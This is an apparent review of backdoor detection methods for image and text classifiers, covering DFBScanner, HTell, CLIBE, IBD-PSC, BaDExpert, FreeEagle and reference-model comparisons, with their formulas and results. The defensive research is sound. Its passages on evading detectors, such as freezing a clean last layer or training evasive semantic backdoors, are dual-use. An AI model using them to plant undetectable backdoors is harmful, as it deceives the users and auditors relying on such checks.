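∂L/∂w_t = (p_t − 1)·f(x̂)  and  ∂L/∂b_t = p_t − 1

Training moves each parameter against its gradient. Since p_t is below 1, every poisoned picture raises b_t in proportion to 1 − p_t and moves w_t towards the picture's features. In many architectures those features are never negative, so each weight rises or stays the same. Pictures with any other label do the opposite, lowering b_t in proportion to p_t.

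In a clean dataset these pushes balance. At the start of training on CIFAR-10, the network gives each class a probability of about 0.1. The 5,000 airplanes push the airplane bias up by 0.9 each, and the 45,000 other pictures push it down by 0.1 each, so both sides total 4,500. Relabeling 5,000 pictures from other classes as airplanes raises the upward total to 9,000 and lowers the downward total to 4,000.

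The imbalance shrinks as the network fits the data, and the last layer doesn't always end up with large weights or a large bias. To see why, write the features of the triggered picture as f(x) + δ, where δ is the change that the trigger causes. To beat the true class j by a margin Δ, the network needs

(w_t − w_j)·f(x) + (w_t − w_j)·δ + (b_t − b_j) ≥ Δ

The same picture without the trigger must still go to class j, so the first and third terms must sum to less than zero. The middle term alone must therefore exceed Δ. A higher bias can help, but it cannot create a backdoor by itself, because it also applies to clean pictures.

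The network can make the middle term large in two ways. It can lengthen w_t in the direction of δ, which shows in the last layer's weights. Or its earlier layers can turn the trigger into features that genuine pictures of the target class have, in which case w_t already points along δ and the last layer's weights don't have to grow. When δ is small, as with some invisible triggers, Yu and colleagues expect the network to adjust a few weights or the bias, because enlarging all of w_t would disrupt the classification of clean pictures.

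The backdoor's target class stands out in different ways in different networks. In a ResNet-18 and a GoogLeNet with Blend backdoors, the target's median weight was ordinary, but its upper quartile was the highest of the ten classes. The target also had the largest bias in the ResNet-18. In a ResNet-18 variant with an ISSBA backdoor, the target had a longer tail of low weights than the other classes. DQ, an earlier detector that checks only each class's average weight, caught 64.1% of the backdoored networks in the paper's comparison and wrongly flagged 11.4% of the clean ones.

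DFBScanner therefore draws on 62 indicators, including averages, spreads, vector lengths, biases and the angles between classes' weight vectors. One of them, weight certainty, is supposed to capture how sure the network is of a class:

C_i = 1 − norm( K / (K + Σⱼ W_ij) )

where W_ij is the j-th weight of class i and "norm" rescales the values across classes to run from 0 to 1. The fraction comes from a measure of epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty due to a lack of knowledge, in which the sum stands for the amount of evidence. But the number of weights is the same for every class, so as long as K plus the sum is positive, weight certainty puts the classes in exactly the same order as their average weight. It doesn't measure the certainty of any prediction.

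The rescaling also gives the top class a value of 1 in every network, so the height of the peak can't distinguish backdoored networks from clean ones. DFBScanner averages the selected indicators for each class and compares the resulting profile of K numbers with the average profile of clean networks. If the cosine similarity (a measure of how similar two lists of numbers are, ignoring their overall scale) is too low, DFBScanner flags the network and names the highest-scoring class as the target.

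Yu and colleagues built a benchmark of more than 5,000 backdoored networks with 12 architectures and 20 types of trigger. Their headline result is a TPR of 97.17% and an FPR of 0.95% (two false alarms) on a subset of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks, at about 1 millisecond per network. On the larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean networks, the TPR was 97.22% and the FPR was 4.19% (16 false alarms). CIFAR-10 was the hardest dataset, with a TPR of 90.2% and an FPR of 7.1%. The misses there were concentrated in two architectures that end in several fully connected layers, and Yu and colleagues think these layers spread the anomaly out.

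DFBScanner needs no images, but Yu and colleagues used 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks to choose its indicators and thresholds for each architecture and dataset. The backdoored networks carried the same kinds of attack as the test set. When they used only a random half of the attacks, the TPR fell by no more than about two percentage points on any dataset. A more serious weakness follows from the algebra above. If the attacker takes the last layer from a clean network and freezes it during poisoning, only the earlier layers can learn the backdoor, and DFBScanner's TPR drops to 11.7% on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on GTSRB.

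### Feeding random features to the last layers

If a backdoor can show up in the weights, the bias or a mixture of the two, it may be simpler to measure their combined effect. HTell, from *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin et al., 2026), does this by skipping the earlier layers and feeding lists of random numbers into the network's head, the part that turns features into logits.

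The head gives each random list, or probe, a probability for every class. With N probes, the average confidence in class i is

r_i = (1/N) · Σₙ p_{n,i}

These averages add up to 1, so an even ten-class head would give each class 0.1. HTell flags the network if the largest average exceeds a threshold, and names the class with that average as the target. The threshold was 0.179 for one set of networks that classify photographs of house numbers, and 0.081 for a set that classify the 43 kinds of traffic sign in GTSRB, where an even share would be 0.023.

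A backdoored head should favour the target class because poisoning enlarges the region of feature space that the network assigns to that class. More of the random probes then land inside that region, or close enough to raise the target's probability.

The probes must have a similar range of values to real features, so HTell first passes a few images of random noise through the earlier layers to see what values come out. If the values are never negative, it draws each probe value from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. If they take both signs, it uses a normal distribution centred on zero. The choice of distribution has a large effect on detection. For ResNet-18, the uniform distribution gave a TPR of 99.1% and an FPR of 1.1%, while the normal distribution gave 81.3% and 8.2%. For EfficientNet, the normal distribution gave 96.8% and 0%, while the uniform distribution gave 62.5% and 10%.

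HTell had a TPR of 99.03% and an FPR of 2.11% on 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean networks, and took 12.69 milliseconds per network. Like DFBScanner, it relied on a calibration set, in this case 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks. Freezing the head also defeats it, cutting the TPR to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on GTSRB.

HTell's simple rule also assumes a single peak. All-to-all attacks may not produce one, and Yu and colleagues found that attacks that keep correct labels may not either. For these attacks, they compare a network's whole list of averages with those of clean networks, as DFBScanner does. On four correct-label attacks, this variant detected 97.7% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 3 of 30 clean ones.

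### Text models with two to four classes

Looking for an outlier among classes works poorly when there are very few classes. A sentiment classifier has only two, positive and negative, and one will have the higher score whether or not the model is backdoored. In *CLIBE*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues adapted MM-BD to text classifiers with two to four classes, and MM-BD's AUROC was below 0.5 in 14 of 24 tests.

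Their own detector, CLIBE, targets backdoors whose trigger is a property of the text, such as a poetic style, a certain sentence structure or a machine-written continuation. No particular word sets them off. Zeng and colleagues expect the neurons that respond to such a trigger to stay inactive on ordinary text, but a small change to the network's weights might activate them anyway. CLIBE searches for that change:

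1. Collect ordinary texts that the suspect network classifies with high confidence, for example above 90%.
2. Choose a source class s and a target class t. Using at most 80 texts from s, adjust three weight matrices in one of the network's attention layers until it labels those texts t. A strict limit on the adjustment is essential, since a large enough change would make any network give every text the same label.
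3. Run the altered network on the remaining texts from s. For each one, record the logit of t minus the highest other logit.
4. Sort these differences into bins of width 0.5 and compute the entropy of the result, −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ, where qᵢ is the share of texts in bin i.
5. Repeat for every pair of classes and keep the lowest entropy. Flag the network if it is below 2.0.

In a backdoored network, the change should also push texts that weren't used in the search towards t, all by a similar amount. In a clean network, it should work on only some texts. Zeng and colleagues illustrate this with two toxicity filters. The backdoored filter had an entropy of 1.11, equivalent to about three equally full bins, and the clean one had 2.89, equivalent to 18.

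Low entropy is therefore suspicious, as with STRIP, but here entropy measures how much the shift varies between texts, regardless of its direction. The entropy would be just as low if the weight change failed by the same amount on every text. Zeng and colleagues accept this because an attacker could evade a detector based on large logit differences by training the backdoor to have only moderate confidence.

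The tests covered three kinds of trigger on four datasets and two types of language model, with 40 backdoored and 40 clean networks each time. CLIBE's AUROC ranged from 0.905 to 1.000. Without the weight change, the TPR for one trigger on a news classifier fell from 97.5% to 7.5%, the same as the FPR. CLIBE did less well when the trigger worked on only one source class, with an AUROC of 0.758 for sentence-structure triggers of that kind. It is also slow, taking about six minutes for a two-class model and 13 for a four-class one.

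### Confidence about pictures that belong to no class

A classifier should have low confidence on a picture that fits none of its classes. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a backdoor leaves "blind spots" where the network has high confidence on such pictures. In a first experiment, adding known triggers to images such as random noise raised the confidence of backdoored networks much more than that of a clean network.

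A defender does not know the trigger, so their detector, TRODO, searches for a substitute. It takes clean pictures and distorts them so heavily that they no longer belong to any class. If the defender has no clean pictures from the right dataset, it distorts images from Tiny ImageNet instead. It then makes small changes to the pixels of each picture to raise the network's highest class probability as far as possible. The detection score is the average rise:

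S = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ conf(xᵢ*) − conf(xᵢ) ]

where xᵢ is a distorted picture, xᵢ* is the same picture after the changes, and conf is the highest class probability. If the average confidence goes from 0.15 to 0.50 in a clean network and from 0.15 to 0.85 in a suspect one, their scores are 0.35 and 0.70.

Mirzaei and colleagues set the size of the permitted changes to the smallest that raises a separate clean network's average confidence on the distorted pictures to 0.5. They also set the threshold from that network's scores. TRODO correctly classified 90.7% of networks with some clean pictures and 79.4% with none.

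TRODO does not compare classes, so it doesn't matter whether the attack targets one class or many. Distorted images work better than plain noise because they lie closer to the boundaries between classes, so small changes can move them across.

### When a clean class stands out

A model may be unusually confident in a class for reasons unrelated to an attack. Some classes are easier to recognise than others, and some have more training images. The number of images affects the airplane bias directly, because the bias gradient depends only on the labels and the network's probabilities. At the start of training, a clean dataset with 10,000 genuine airplanes would therefore push the bias up exactly as much as one with 5,000 airplanes and 5,000 poisoned pictures.

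Wang and colleagues tested how MM-BD handles uneven class sizes by training clean networks on a subset of CIFAR-10 with 1,000 images in each of nine classes and more in the tenth, trucks. MM-BD tolerated a moderate surplus of trucks but raised false alarms when the surplus was severe. They suspect that uneven class sizes also explain its false alarms on GTSRB. Uneven class sizes can't explain all of MM-BD's detections, however, because it still flagged a network they trained on a poisoned dataset with 4,000 images in every class (p = 2.7 × 10⁻⁷).

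Wang and colleagues also built a clean network to fool their own detector, MM-BD, by adding a term to the training loss that rewarded a large margin for one class. The network had a normal accuracy of 91.4%, but MM-BD gave it a p-value of 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹, which is stronger evidence of a backdoor than the poisoned network had produced. They reasonably reply that no honest developer would train a network this way. Still, the result means that a tiny p-value shows only that one class differs from the others, and should not be read as the probability that the network is clean.

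"Intrinsic" backdoors are harder to handle. They occur when the images of a class share a feature so consistent that the network treats it like a trigger. Wang and colleagues say that ruling them out is an open problem. They suspect intrinsic backdoors in classifiers of 3D point clouds, where MM-BD flagged 2 of 10 clean networks and missed 3 of 10 backdoored ones.

If nine classes have a transfer ratio of 100% and the tenth has 95%, a standard outlier test may flag the tenth because the other nine do not vary. To avoid flagging such small differences, DTInspector treats a network as clean whenever every ratio is above 90%.

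A more general remedy is to compare each class with the same class in clean networks. If stop signs are easy for every network trained on GTSRB, a high score for stop signs is no longer suspicious. This may be why DFBScanner flagged only 1 of 150 clean GTSRB networks, although the dataset's classes differ greatly in size. Wang and colleagues object that a defender who had a clean network for the task could just use it. This objection is stronger for a single buyer than for a platform that checks thousands of uploads.

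A platform may not need any networks that it knows to be clean. Yu and colleagues mixed 18 backdoored CIFAR-10 networks with 126 clean ones, compared their DFBScanner profiles with one another, and flagged the outliers. They caught 17 of the 18 with no false alarms. This method only works if most of the networks are clean.

The remaining option is to test each flagged model. Zeng and colleagues ran CLIBE on 49 popular text models from Hugging Face, a site where people share trained models, and it flagged three. They then gave these models texts containing the three kinds of trigger. Two of the models, with entropies of about 1.9, made few mistakes and were probably false alarms. The third, a toxicity filter with an entropy of 1.1 and more than 190,000 downloads in the previous month, misclassified 96% of the texts that had a machine-written continuation. Zeng and colleagues suspect a planted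 backdoor, but a filter that handles such continuations badly would fail in the same way, so the test doesn't show that anyone planted the weakness.

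## Scoring by agreement between altered copies of one network

Papers on backdoor detection use "sub-model" for several things. A defender can make one by switching off some of the suspect network's units, scaling its parameters, fine-tuning a copy (training it further on a small dataset) or cutting the network in two. These alterations allow different comparisons, and a backdoor does not always make the sub-model agree more with the original.

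| Alteration | What the detector compares | Effect of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Switch units off | The original's prediction with the damaged copies' predictions | More agreement on triggered images than on clean ones |
| Scale parameters | The original's prediction with the copies' confidence in it | More agreement on triggered images |
| Fine-tune on wrong labels | The original's prediction with the copy's confidence in it | More agreement on triggered images |
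| Fine-tune on correct labels | The original's prediction with the copy's confidence in it | Less agreement on triggered images |
| Cut in two | The classes with one another, using only the second part | The target class gets unusually high probabilities from other classes' features |

Detectors of this kind build their sub-models from the suspect network itself. PSBD, for example, does this by switching units off. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) instead measures how similar the suspect is to other models.

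### Scaling the parameters

The detector SCALE-UP multiplies an image's pixel values and checks whether the prediction stays the same. But a pixel value cannot exceed 255, so multiplication turns bright areas white, and a white trigger patch can disappear into them. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) instead scales the network's parameters, which have no upper limit.

They change the batch normalisation layers, which most modern image networks contain. Such a layer standardises each feature and then applies two learned numbers, a scale γ and a shift β:

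b = γ · (a − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here a is the feature's value, μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. IBD-PSC multiplies γ and β by 1.5, which multiplies the layer's output by 1.5. Doing this in several layers makes the network's final features much larger.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Starting from the last batch normalisation layer and working backwards, scale one more layer at a time until the network misclassifies more than 60% of a small set of clean images. Let k be the number of layers scaled at that point.
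2. Make n copies of the network. Scale the last k layers in the first copy, the last k + 1 in the second, and so on.
3. Classify the incoming image with the original network. Call the predicted class y′.
4. Average the copies' confidence in y′, and flag the image if the average is above a threshold.

With F_i as the copy whose last i layers are scaled, the score is

PSC(x) = (1/n) · Σᵢ F_i(x)_{y′}, for i from k to k + n − 1

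Hou and colleagues used five copies, a threshold of 0.9 and 100 clean images. High scores are suspicious, so the score's sign does not need flipping to compute AUROC.

Suppose k is 10 and the defender makes four copies, with the last 10, 11, 12 and 13 layers scaled. The original network classifies a clean picture as "frog", and the copies' confidences in "frog" are 0.80, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.05. These average 0.35, so the picture passes. The original network classifies a frog picture containing the trigger as "airplane", and the copies' confidences in "airplane" are 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.94. These average 0.97, so IBD-PSC flags the picture.

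Hou and colleagues' main tests covered seven attacks on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. IBD-PSC's AUROC ranged from 0.940 to 1.000, and SCALE-UP's from 0.309 to 0.969. In a network without a backdoor, the copies' confidence fell at almost the same rate for triggered and clean images, which suggests that the backdoor causes the difference seen in backdoored networks.

### Why larger features should favour the target class

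Hou and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. They assume that each class's features form a Gaussian cloud, with a centre and a spread σ. The trigger has to move images from every other class into the target's cloud, and they conclude that the target's spread, σ_t, must be the largest. For a list of features b far from the origin, the target's lead over another class c in log probability is then roughly

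(‖b‖² / 2) · (1/σ_c² − 1/σ_t²)

where ‖b‖ is the length of b. The second bracket is positive if σ_t is larger than σ_c, so the target's lead grows as the features get larger. Beyond some length, the network should assign every image to the target class. Clean images from other classes would therefore change class, while triggered images would stay where they were.

The weak step in the proof is the claim about σ_t, which requires the trigger to work from all, or at least most, possible starting points in feature space. If the trigger worked from every point, the network would assign clean pictures to the target class too. Real features occupy a limited region, and a large enough shift could move all of them across the boundary even if every class had the same spread.

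The experiments don't fully match the theorem either. The theorem implies that scaling any one layer by a large enough factor will send clean images to the target class. In a network with an Adaptive-Patch backdoor, multiplying the first layer's parameters by 100,000 sent only 0.44% of clean images to the target class. In a WaNet network, multiplying the fifteenth layer's parameters by 10 sent all of them. This variation is why IBD-PSC applies a small factor to many layers. The theorem is best read as a reason to try scaling, and the evidence that scaling works is experimental.

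### Later tests of IBD-PSC

In *TED++*, Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared IBD-PSC with their own detector. Two of them had also worked on IBD-PSC, so they probably set it up carefully. The table compares some of their AUROCs for IBD-PSC with those originally reported.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, original test | CIFAR-10, re-test | GTSRB, re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.964 |
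| Blend | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.912 |
| WaNet | 0.984 | 0.974 | 0.886 |
| Adaptive-Patch | 0.999 | 0.886 | 0.971 |
| TaCT | 0.986 | 0.834 | 0.488 |
| SSDT | not tested | 0.485 | 0.531 |

The TaCT and SSDT attacks use triggers that work only on images from certain source classes, and SSDT's trigger also varies from image to image. IBD-PSC did little better than guessing against SSDT on both datasets and against TaCT on GTSRB. On Tiny ImageNet, its AUROC against SSDT was 0.335, so it usually scored triggered images as less suspicious than clean ones.

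This is probably because the network must still recognise the source class before it responds to the trigger. Scaling disrupts that recognition, so predictions for triggered images become as unstable as those for clean images. Attacks with several target classes cause a similar problem. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025), predictions for triggered images stayed stable under scaling only when there was a single target class.

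IBD-PSC can also fail against attacks that keep correct labels. In the original tests, it detected the label-consistent attack with an AUROC of 0.980. But it detected only 2.7% of triggered CIFAR-10 images from a newer correct-label attack, *Checkerboard* (2026), while flagging 5.2% of clean ones. The copies' confidence fell in much the same way on triggered and clean images.

Results also vary with the setting. In Lin and colleagues' study of datasets with uneven class sizes, IBD-PSC had a TPR of 99.4% and an FPR of 4.5% against BadNets in one setting, but a TPR of 51.7% and an FPR of 17.8% in another.

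### Fine-tuning a copy to forget the normal task

Scaling damages the normal task but may leave the backdoor intact. *BaDExpert* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2023) removes the normal task more deliberately. It fine-tunes a copy of the suspect network at a low learning rate on a small set of clean images, each mislabelled as the next class in the list. The copy soon misclassifies ordinary images but still responds to the trigger, probably because the fine-tuning images never contain the trigger and so training does little to change that response.

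Xie and colleagues call this copy the backdoor expert. If it had forgotten the normal task completely, the detector could reject any input on which the copy and the original agree. Both networks would classify a frog image containing the trigger as "airplane", but only the original would classify a clean frog image as "frog".

The forgetting is not complete in practice, so BaDExpert uses confidences and adds a second copy, fine-tuned on the same clean images with correct labels. This copy keeps the normal task and loses some of the backdoor. If the original network predicts class y′, the score is

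S(x) = P_wrong(y′ | x) / P_correct(y′ | x)

where P_wrong and P_correct are the confidences of the copies fine-tuned on wrong and correct labels. (Xie and colleagues write the ratio the other way up and flag low values.) For a triggered frog, the copies' confidences in "airplane" might be 0.95 and 0.20, giving a score of 4.75. For a clean frog, their confidences in "frog" might be 0.02 and 0.96, giving 0.02.

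Xie and colleagues justify the ratio with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that the best test between two hypotheses compares how likely the observation is under each. The lemma applies here only if the confidences are accurate probabilities. They do not assume this, and adjust the rule to fit the confidences they observe.

The table gives BaDExpert's AUROCs on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

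| Attack | How it works | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch, wrong labels | 1.000 |
| Blend | Faint second picture, wrong labels | 0.992 |
| Trojan | Generated trigger, wrong labels | 0.992 |
| Label-consistent | Correct labels, distorted images | 0.990 |
| SIG | Correct labels | 0.998 |
| Dynamic | Trigger varies with the image | 0.991 |
| ISSBA | Trigger varies with the image | 0.961 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | 0.997 |
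| BPP | Trigger varies with the image | 1.000 |
| FT | Fine-tunes a finished network on poisoned data | 0.996 |
| TrojanNN | Implants the backdoor in a finished network | 0.993 |
| SRA | Replaces a small part of a finished network | 1.000 |

The average is about 0.99, compared with 0.835 for SCALE-UP and 0.702 for STRIP in the same tests. The last three attacks alter a trained network, so the defender may have no poisoned training set to inspect.

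BaDExpert needs more clean data than IBD-PSC. Xie and colleagues used 2,000 clean images by default. With smaller sets, the AUROC against the Blend attack mostly stayed above 0.98, but it fell to about 0.95 with 400 images and 0.90 with 200. The wrong-label copy alone scored about 0.95 at every set size, while the correct-label copy alone did well only with more than about 1,000 images. Adding the correct-label copy may therefore make the detector worse when there is very little clean data.

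The method assumes that the backdoor can survive without the normal task. TaCT and all-to-all attacks challenge this assumption because the network must recognise the picture as well as the trigger. BaDExpert still had an AUROC of 0.975 against TaCT and 0.955 against an all-to-all attack. The correct-label copy may explain this, since it should have little confidence in the original's wrong answer even if the other copy has forgotten the backdoor. But these are all Xie and colleagues' own results, and the re-tests of IBD-PSC show how much such figures can fall with a new dataset or attack.

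### Cutting the network in two

IBD-PSC and BaDExpert score incoming images, while *FREEEAGLE*, by Fu, Zhang and colleagues, scores a whole model. It splits the model into a first part that turns an image into features and a second part that turns those features into class probabilities.

In a backdoored network, the second part has to give the trigger's features priority over ordinary ones. Fu and colleagues argue that this slightly raises the target's probability even when the trigger is absent. The difference may be as small as 0.01 against 0.00001, and it does not show reliably on real images, whose features vary in quality. FreeEagle therefore makes artificial features:

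1. Choose where to cut, for example at the eighth layer of a VGG-16 or the tenth of a ResNet-50.
2. For each class c, start from a random list of features h and adjust it until the second part of the network, G, is confident that it belongs to c.
3. Feed the finished features for every class through G, and record the probabilities that G gives to the other classes.
4. For each class, average the probabilities it receives from the other classes' features. Call these averages v.
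5. Measure how far the highest average stands out from the rest.

The second step minimises

CE(G(h), c) + λ‖h‖²

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, which is low when G is confident in c, and the other term keeps the features small. Fu and colleagues set λ to 0.005, run the search twice for each class and average the results. The last step computes

M = (max v − Q₃) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the first and third quartiles of v. This resembles MM-BD, which searches for an image that favours each class. But FreeEagle searches for features, so the trigger's appearance matters less, and it can check every pair of source and target classes.

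In one set of CIFAR-10 networks, M was 0.96 for a clean network and 3.68 for one with a trigger that made it classify birds as frogs. M was 0.40, lower than for the clean network, when the trigger made a network classify dogs as ships. Dogs look like cats, so "cat" already received a high average in the clean network. The backdoor also raised the average for "ship", so neither class stood out.

To catch such cases, Fu and colleagues score each network by the distance between its M and a typical clean value, which they set to 1.0 for colour images. The scores become 0.04 for the clean network and 2.68 and 0.60 for the two backdoored ones. The method works only if clean networks cluster around the chosen value.

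Fu and colleagues report TPRs and FPRs, not AUROCs. Across 24 combinations of dataset, trigger and attack type, each with its own threshold, the TPR was between 70% and 100% and the FPR was at most 5%. A platform that does not know the attack would have to use one threshold for all networks. When they pooled the networks and tested this, the TPR was 65% and the FPR was 4%.

FreeEagle did worse in Yu and colleagues' benchmark, where it detected 37.9% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 12.4% of the clean ones. BARBIE, a later detector that also examines the second part of the network, detected 87.9% of the backdoored networks but wrongly flagged 59.1% of the clean ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that BARBIE's boundary did not account for the variation among clean networks trained from different random starts.

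### Choosing the alteration

An altered copy is useful only if the alteration harms the normal task more than it harms the backdoor. For IBD-PSC, detection improved as the scaling factor increased to about 1.5, then levelled off. Shrinking the parameters made detection worse. BaDExpert's fine-tuning must be gentle enough to leave the backdoor intact, though Xie and colleagues found that the exact learning rate made little difference.

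More copies help against some attacks. Hou and colleagues found that the number of copies hardly mattered for BadNets. For WaNet, and for an attack triggered by rotating the image, detection improved as copies were added, up to five. But every copy must classify every image, so five copies require about five times the computing of an undefended network. Running them in parallel saves time but uses more memory.

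The choice of layers matters more. The table shows IBD-PSC's AUROCs on CIFAR-10 for three ways of choosing them.

| Layers scaled | Blend | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers, working backwards from the last | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Early layers, working forwards from the first | 0.678 | 0.450 |
| All layers | 0.664 | 0.224 |

Hou and colleagues suggest that these triggers look much like ordinary image features in the early layers, so scaling in those layers affects both. FreeEagle's cut also has to leave enough early layers to extract the trigger. As long as it did, the position of the cut made less difference. On GTSRB, cutting a GoogLeNet at layer 10, 16 or 22 gave TPRs of 99%, 93% and 98%.

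### When clean images survive too

Some clean images keep their predictions no matter how the defender alters the network. If IBD-PSC's four copies classify an easy picture of a frog as "frog" with confidences of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.84, the average is 0.92 and the detector wrongly rejects the image. On networks without a backdoor, IBD-PSC flagged 2% to 3% of clean CIFAR-10 images, 6% to 7% of GTSRB images and less than 0.4% of images from the ImageNet subset. Hou and colleagues attribute the higher rate on GTSRB to its simple images, which networks overfit more easily.

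False positives can be concentrated in the backdoor's target class. With WaNet on CIFAR-10, IBD-PSC flagged 69.2% of clean images from the target class and 8.2% of those from other classes. The AUROC was still 0.984, because only one clean image in ten belongs to the target class. With BadNets, the corresponding rates were 0.2% and 1.9%.

The low BadNets rate is surprising because the theorem implies that clean images of the target class should keep their predictions as their features grow. Instead, the scaled copies tended to assign these images to a class that is hard to recognise, such as "cat". Hou and colleagues did not expect this and leave the cause to future work. Without an explanation, a defender can't predict whether a given backdoor will behave like BadNets or WaNet.

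BaDExpert's second copy helps distinguish such clean images from triggered ones. If the wrong-label copy still classifies a clean frog correctly with a confidence of 0.90, the correct-label copy should too, perhaps with 0.97. The score is then 0.93, well below the triggered frog's 4.75.

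## Scoring by similarity to separately trained models

Altered copies of a suspect network don't show what a clean version would look like, because they are all made from the suspect network itself. Reference models trained separately for the same task can show this, but even clean ones differ from one another because each training run starts from different random weights and uses the images in a different order.

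Weights are a poor basis for comparing networks because swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's answer for any picture. IPGuard, a method for recognising stolen networks, checks pictures near the boundaries between classes. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues) rejects it for backdoor detection because a new random start alone changes those boundaries a great deal. A useful distance has to be small between clean networks with different random starts and large between a clean network and a backdoored one.

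### Mystery shopping for semantic backdoors

A semantic backdoor is activated by a certain kind of picture, without any added pattern. To plant one, the attacker adds pictures unrelated to the task to the training set, all labeled with the target class. For one of Berta and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the training images labeled "horse" also included fruit and vegetables. An ordinary photograph of an apple could activate that backdoor, and a detector that searches for a small patch would miss it.

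In the study's scenario, a consumer protection authority poses as a customer of a company that trains networks. It supplies the data and the training settings, and checks whether the network it gets back has a backdoor. The authority can't simply repeat the training and look for identical weights, because parallel computing and rounding errors make exact repetition expensive or impossible. Instead, it does the following:

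1. Train 14 clean networks and 14 with semantic backdoors on trusted computers, using the same architecture, data and settings but different random seeds.
2. Measure the suspect's distance from each clean network and take the median as its score.
3. Find the threshold that best separates the clean and backdoored networks in the pool.
4. Flag the suspect if its score is above the threshold.

The distances between the clean networks show how much variation is normal. The backdoored networks help set the threshold, although the authority has to guess what kind of pictures an attacker might use.

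Berta and colleagues tried several distances. The most reliable one compares the two networks' logits, z₁ and z₂, for the same picture:

d(x) = 1 − z₁·z₂ / (‖z₁‖ ‖z₂‖)

This cosine distance is 0 when one list of logits is a positive multiple of the other, so a network that is only more confident does not count as different. The study summarizes each pair of networks by the standard deviation of d over a set of pictures. Suppose two networks differ by 0.10 on each of ten pictures, and another two differ by 0.05 on nine pictures and 0.55 on the tenth. The average is 0.10 in both cases, but the standard deviation is 0 in the first and 0.15 in the second. A backdoor should look more like the second case, with close agreement on most pictures and a large disagreement on a few.

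The choice of pictures matters as much as the distance. The table compares five choices by Youden's J, which is the TPR minus the FPR. J is about 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. Unlike AUROC, it depends on the threshold. "Robust" networks have had adversarial training, which uses pictures with small changes designed to fool them. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Pictures used for the comparison | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, robust | Imagenette, ordinary | Imagenette, robust | Imagenette, robust, with evasive backdoors |
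|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test pictures | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Test pictures altered to fool the network | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | – |
| Inverted pictures | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Training pictures | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.64 | – |
| Random noise | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.29 | – |

Adversarial training improved the best result on both datasets, and the authority can demand it as part of the order. But each of the first four columns is based on 28 networks, so two mistakes lower J from 1.00 to 0.86, and even a perfect score has a lower 95% confidence limit of 0.80.

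The last column is a harder test because the company starts from a clean network and plants the backdoor while keeping the logits for ordinary training pictures close to the clean network's. This makes ordinary pictures much less useful for detection. On a mixture of 25 clean networks and 25 backdoored ones, 15 of them evasive, test pictures gave a J of 0.48, or 37 correct decisions out of 50. Inverted pictures gave 0.72, or 43 out of 50.

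Inversion works backwards from the suspect network to a picture. Berta and colleagues first search for a feature vector that the network confidently assigns to a class, such as "horse", but that points in a different direction from the feature vectors of real horses. They then train a small generator network to draw a picture with those features. For the network that had learned to call fruit "horse", the generated pictures looked like fruit. Clean networks should respond differently to such pictures, which increases the distance.

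Inverted pictures don't always work. On a task with 100 faces, they gave a J of only 0.07, while training pictures gave 0.71. They also did badly on CIFAR-10 with the ConvNeXt architecture, where J was 0.21. None of these networks had been adversarially trained, which may be part of the reason.

Comparing a network with references can work better than comparing its classes with each other when every class has a backdoor. When Berta and colleagues put a different semantic backdoor in each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, comparison with references had a J of 1.00 with every set of pictures except random noise. SODA, which looks for an outlier among the classes, had a J of 0.14 on ordinary networks and 0.21 on robust ones.

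The authority doesn't need any provider to be honest, but it must know the training data, architecture and settings, so it can't test a service built on a company's private data. Training the pool takes about a hundred times as much compute as training one network, but the authority can reuse the pool for as long as the test task stays secret. A high score doesn't prove there is a backdoor, because a model could also get one if the company trained it for fewer epochs than agreed to save money, though a consumer authority would want to know about that too.

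### Repeating the same stretch of training

A customer who cannot afford to train a pool of models can pay several providers to run the same training. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) reduce the ordinary variation between honestly trained models by having every provider start from the same weights. Their method, RTTD, divides the training into short stretches. One provider's server, the primary, runs all of them. For some stretches, the customer also sends the current weights to the other servers, and each trains for the same number of steps on the same data. Because each stretch is short, the weights on honest servers have little time to diverge.

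Jia and colleagues measure the distance between the returned networks with Zest. For each picture in a reference set, Zest covers random parts of the picture, records how a network's prediction changes, and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's weights show how much each part of the picture affects the prediction. Two networks are close if their linear models have similar weights across the reference set.

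Sixteen servers form 120 pairs. If the customer assumes that eight servers are honest, 28 of those pairs contain only honest servers. Each malicious server is expected to plant a different backdoor, so the distances involving malicious servers should vary widely. RTTD sorts all 120 distances, finds the 28 consecutive ones with the smallest variance, and treats them as the honest pairs. An honest server should have seven distances that fit this cluster. RTTD assesses the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution.

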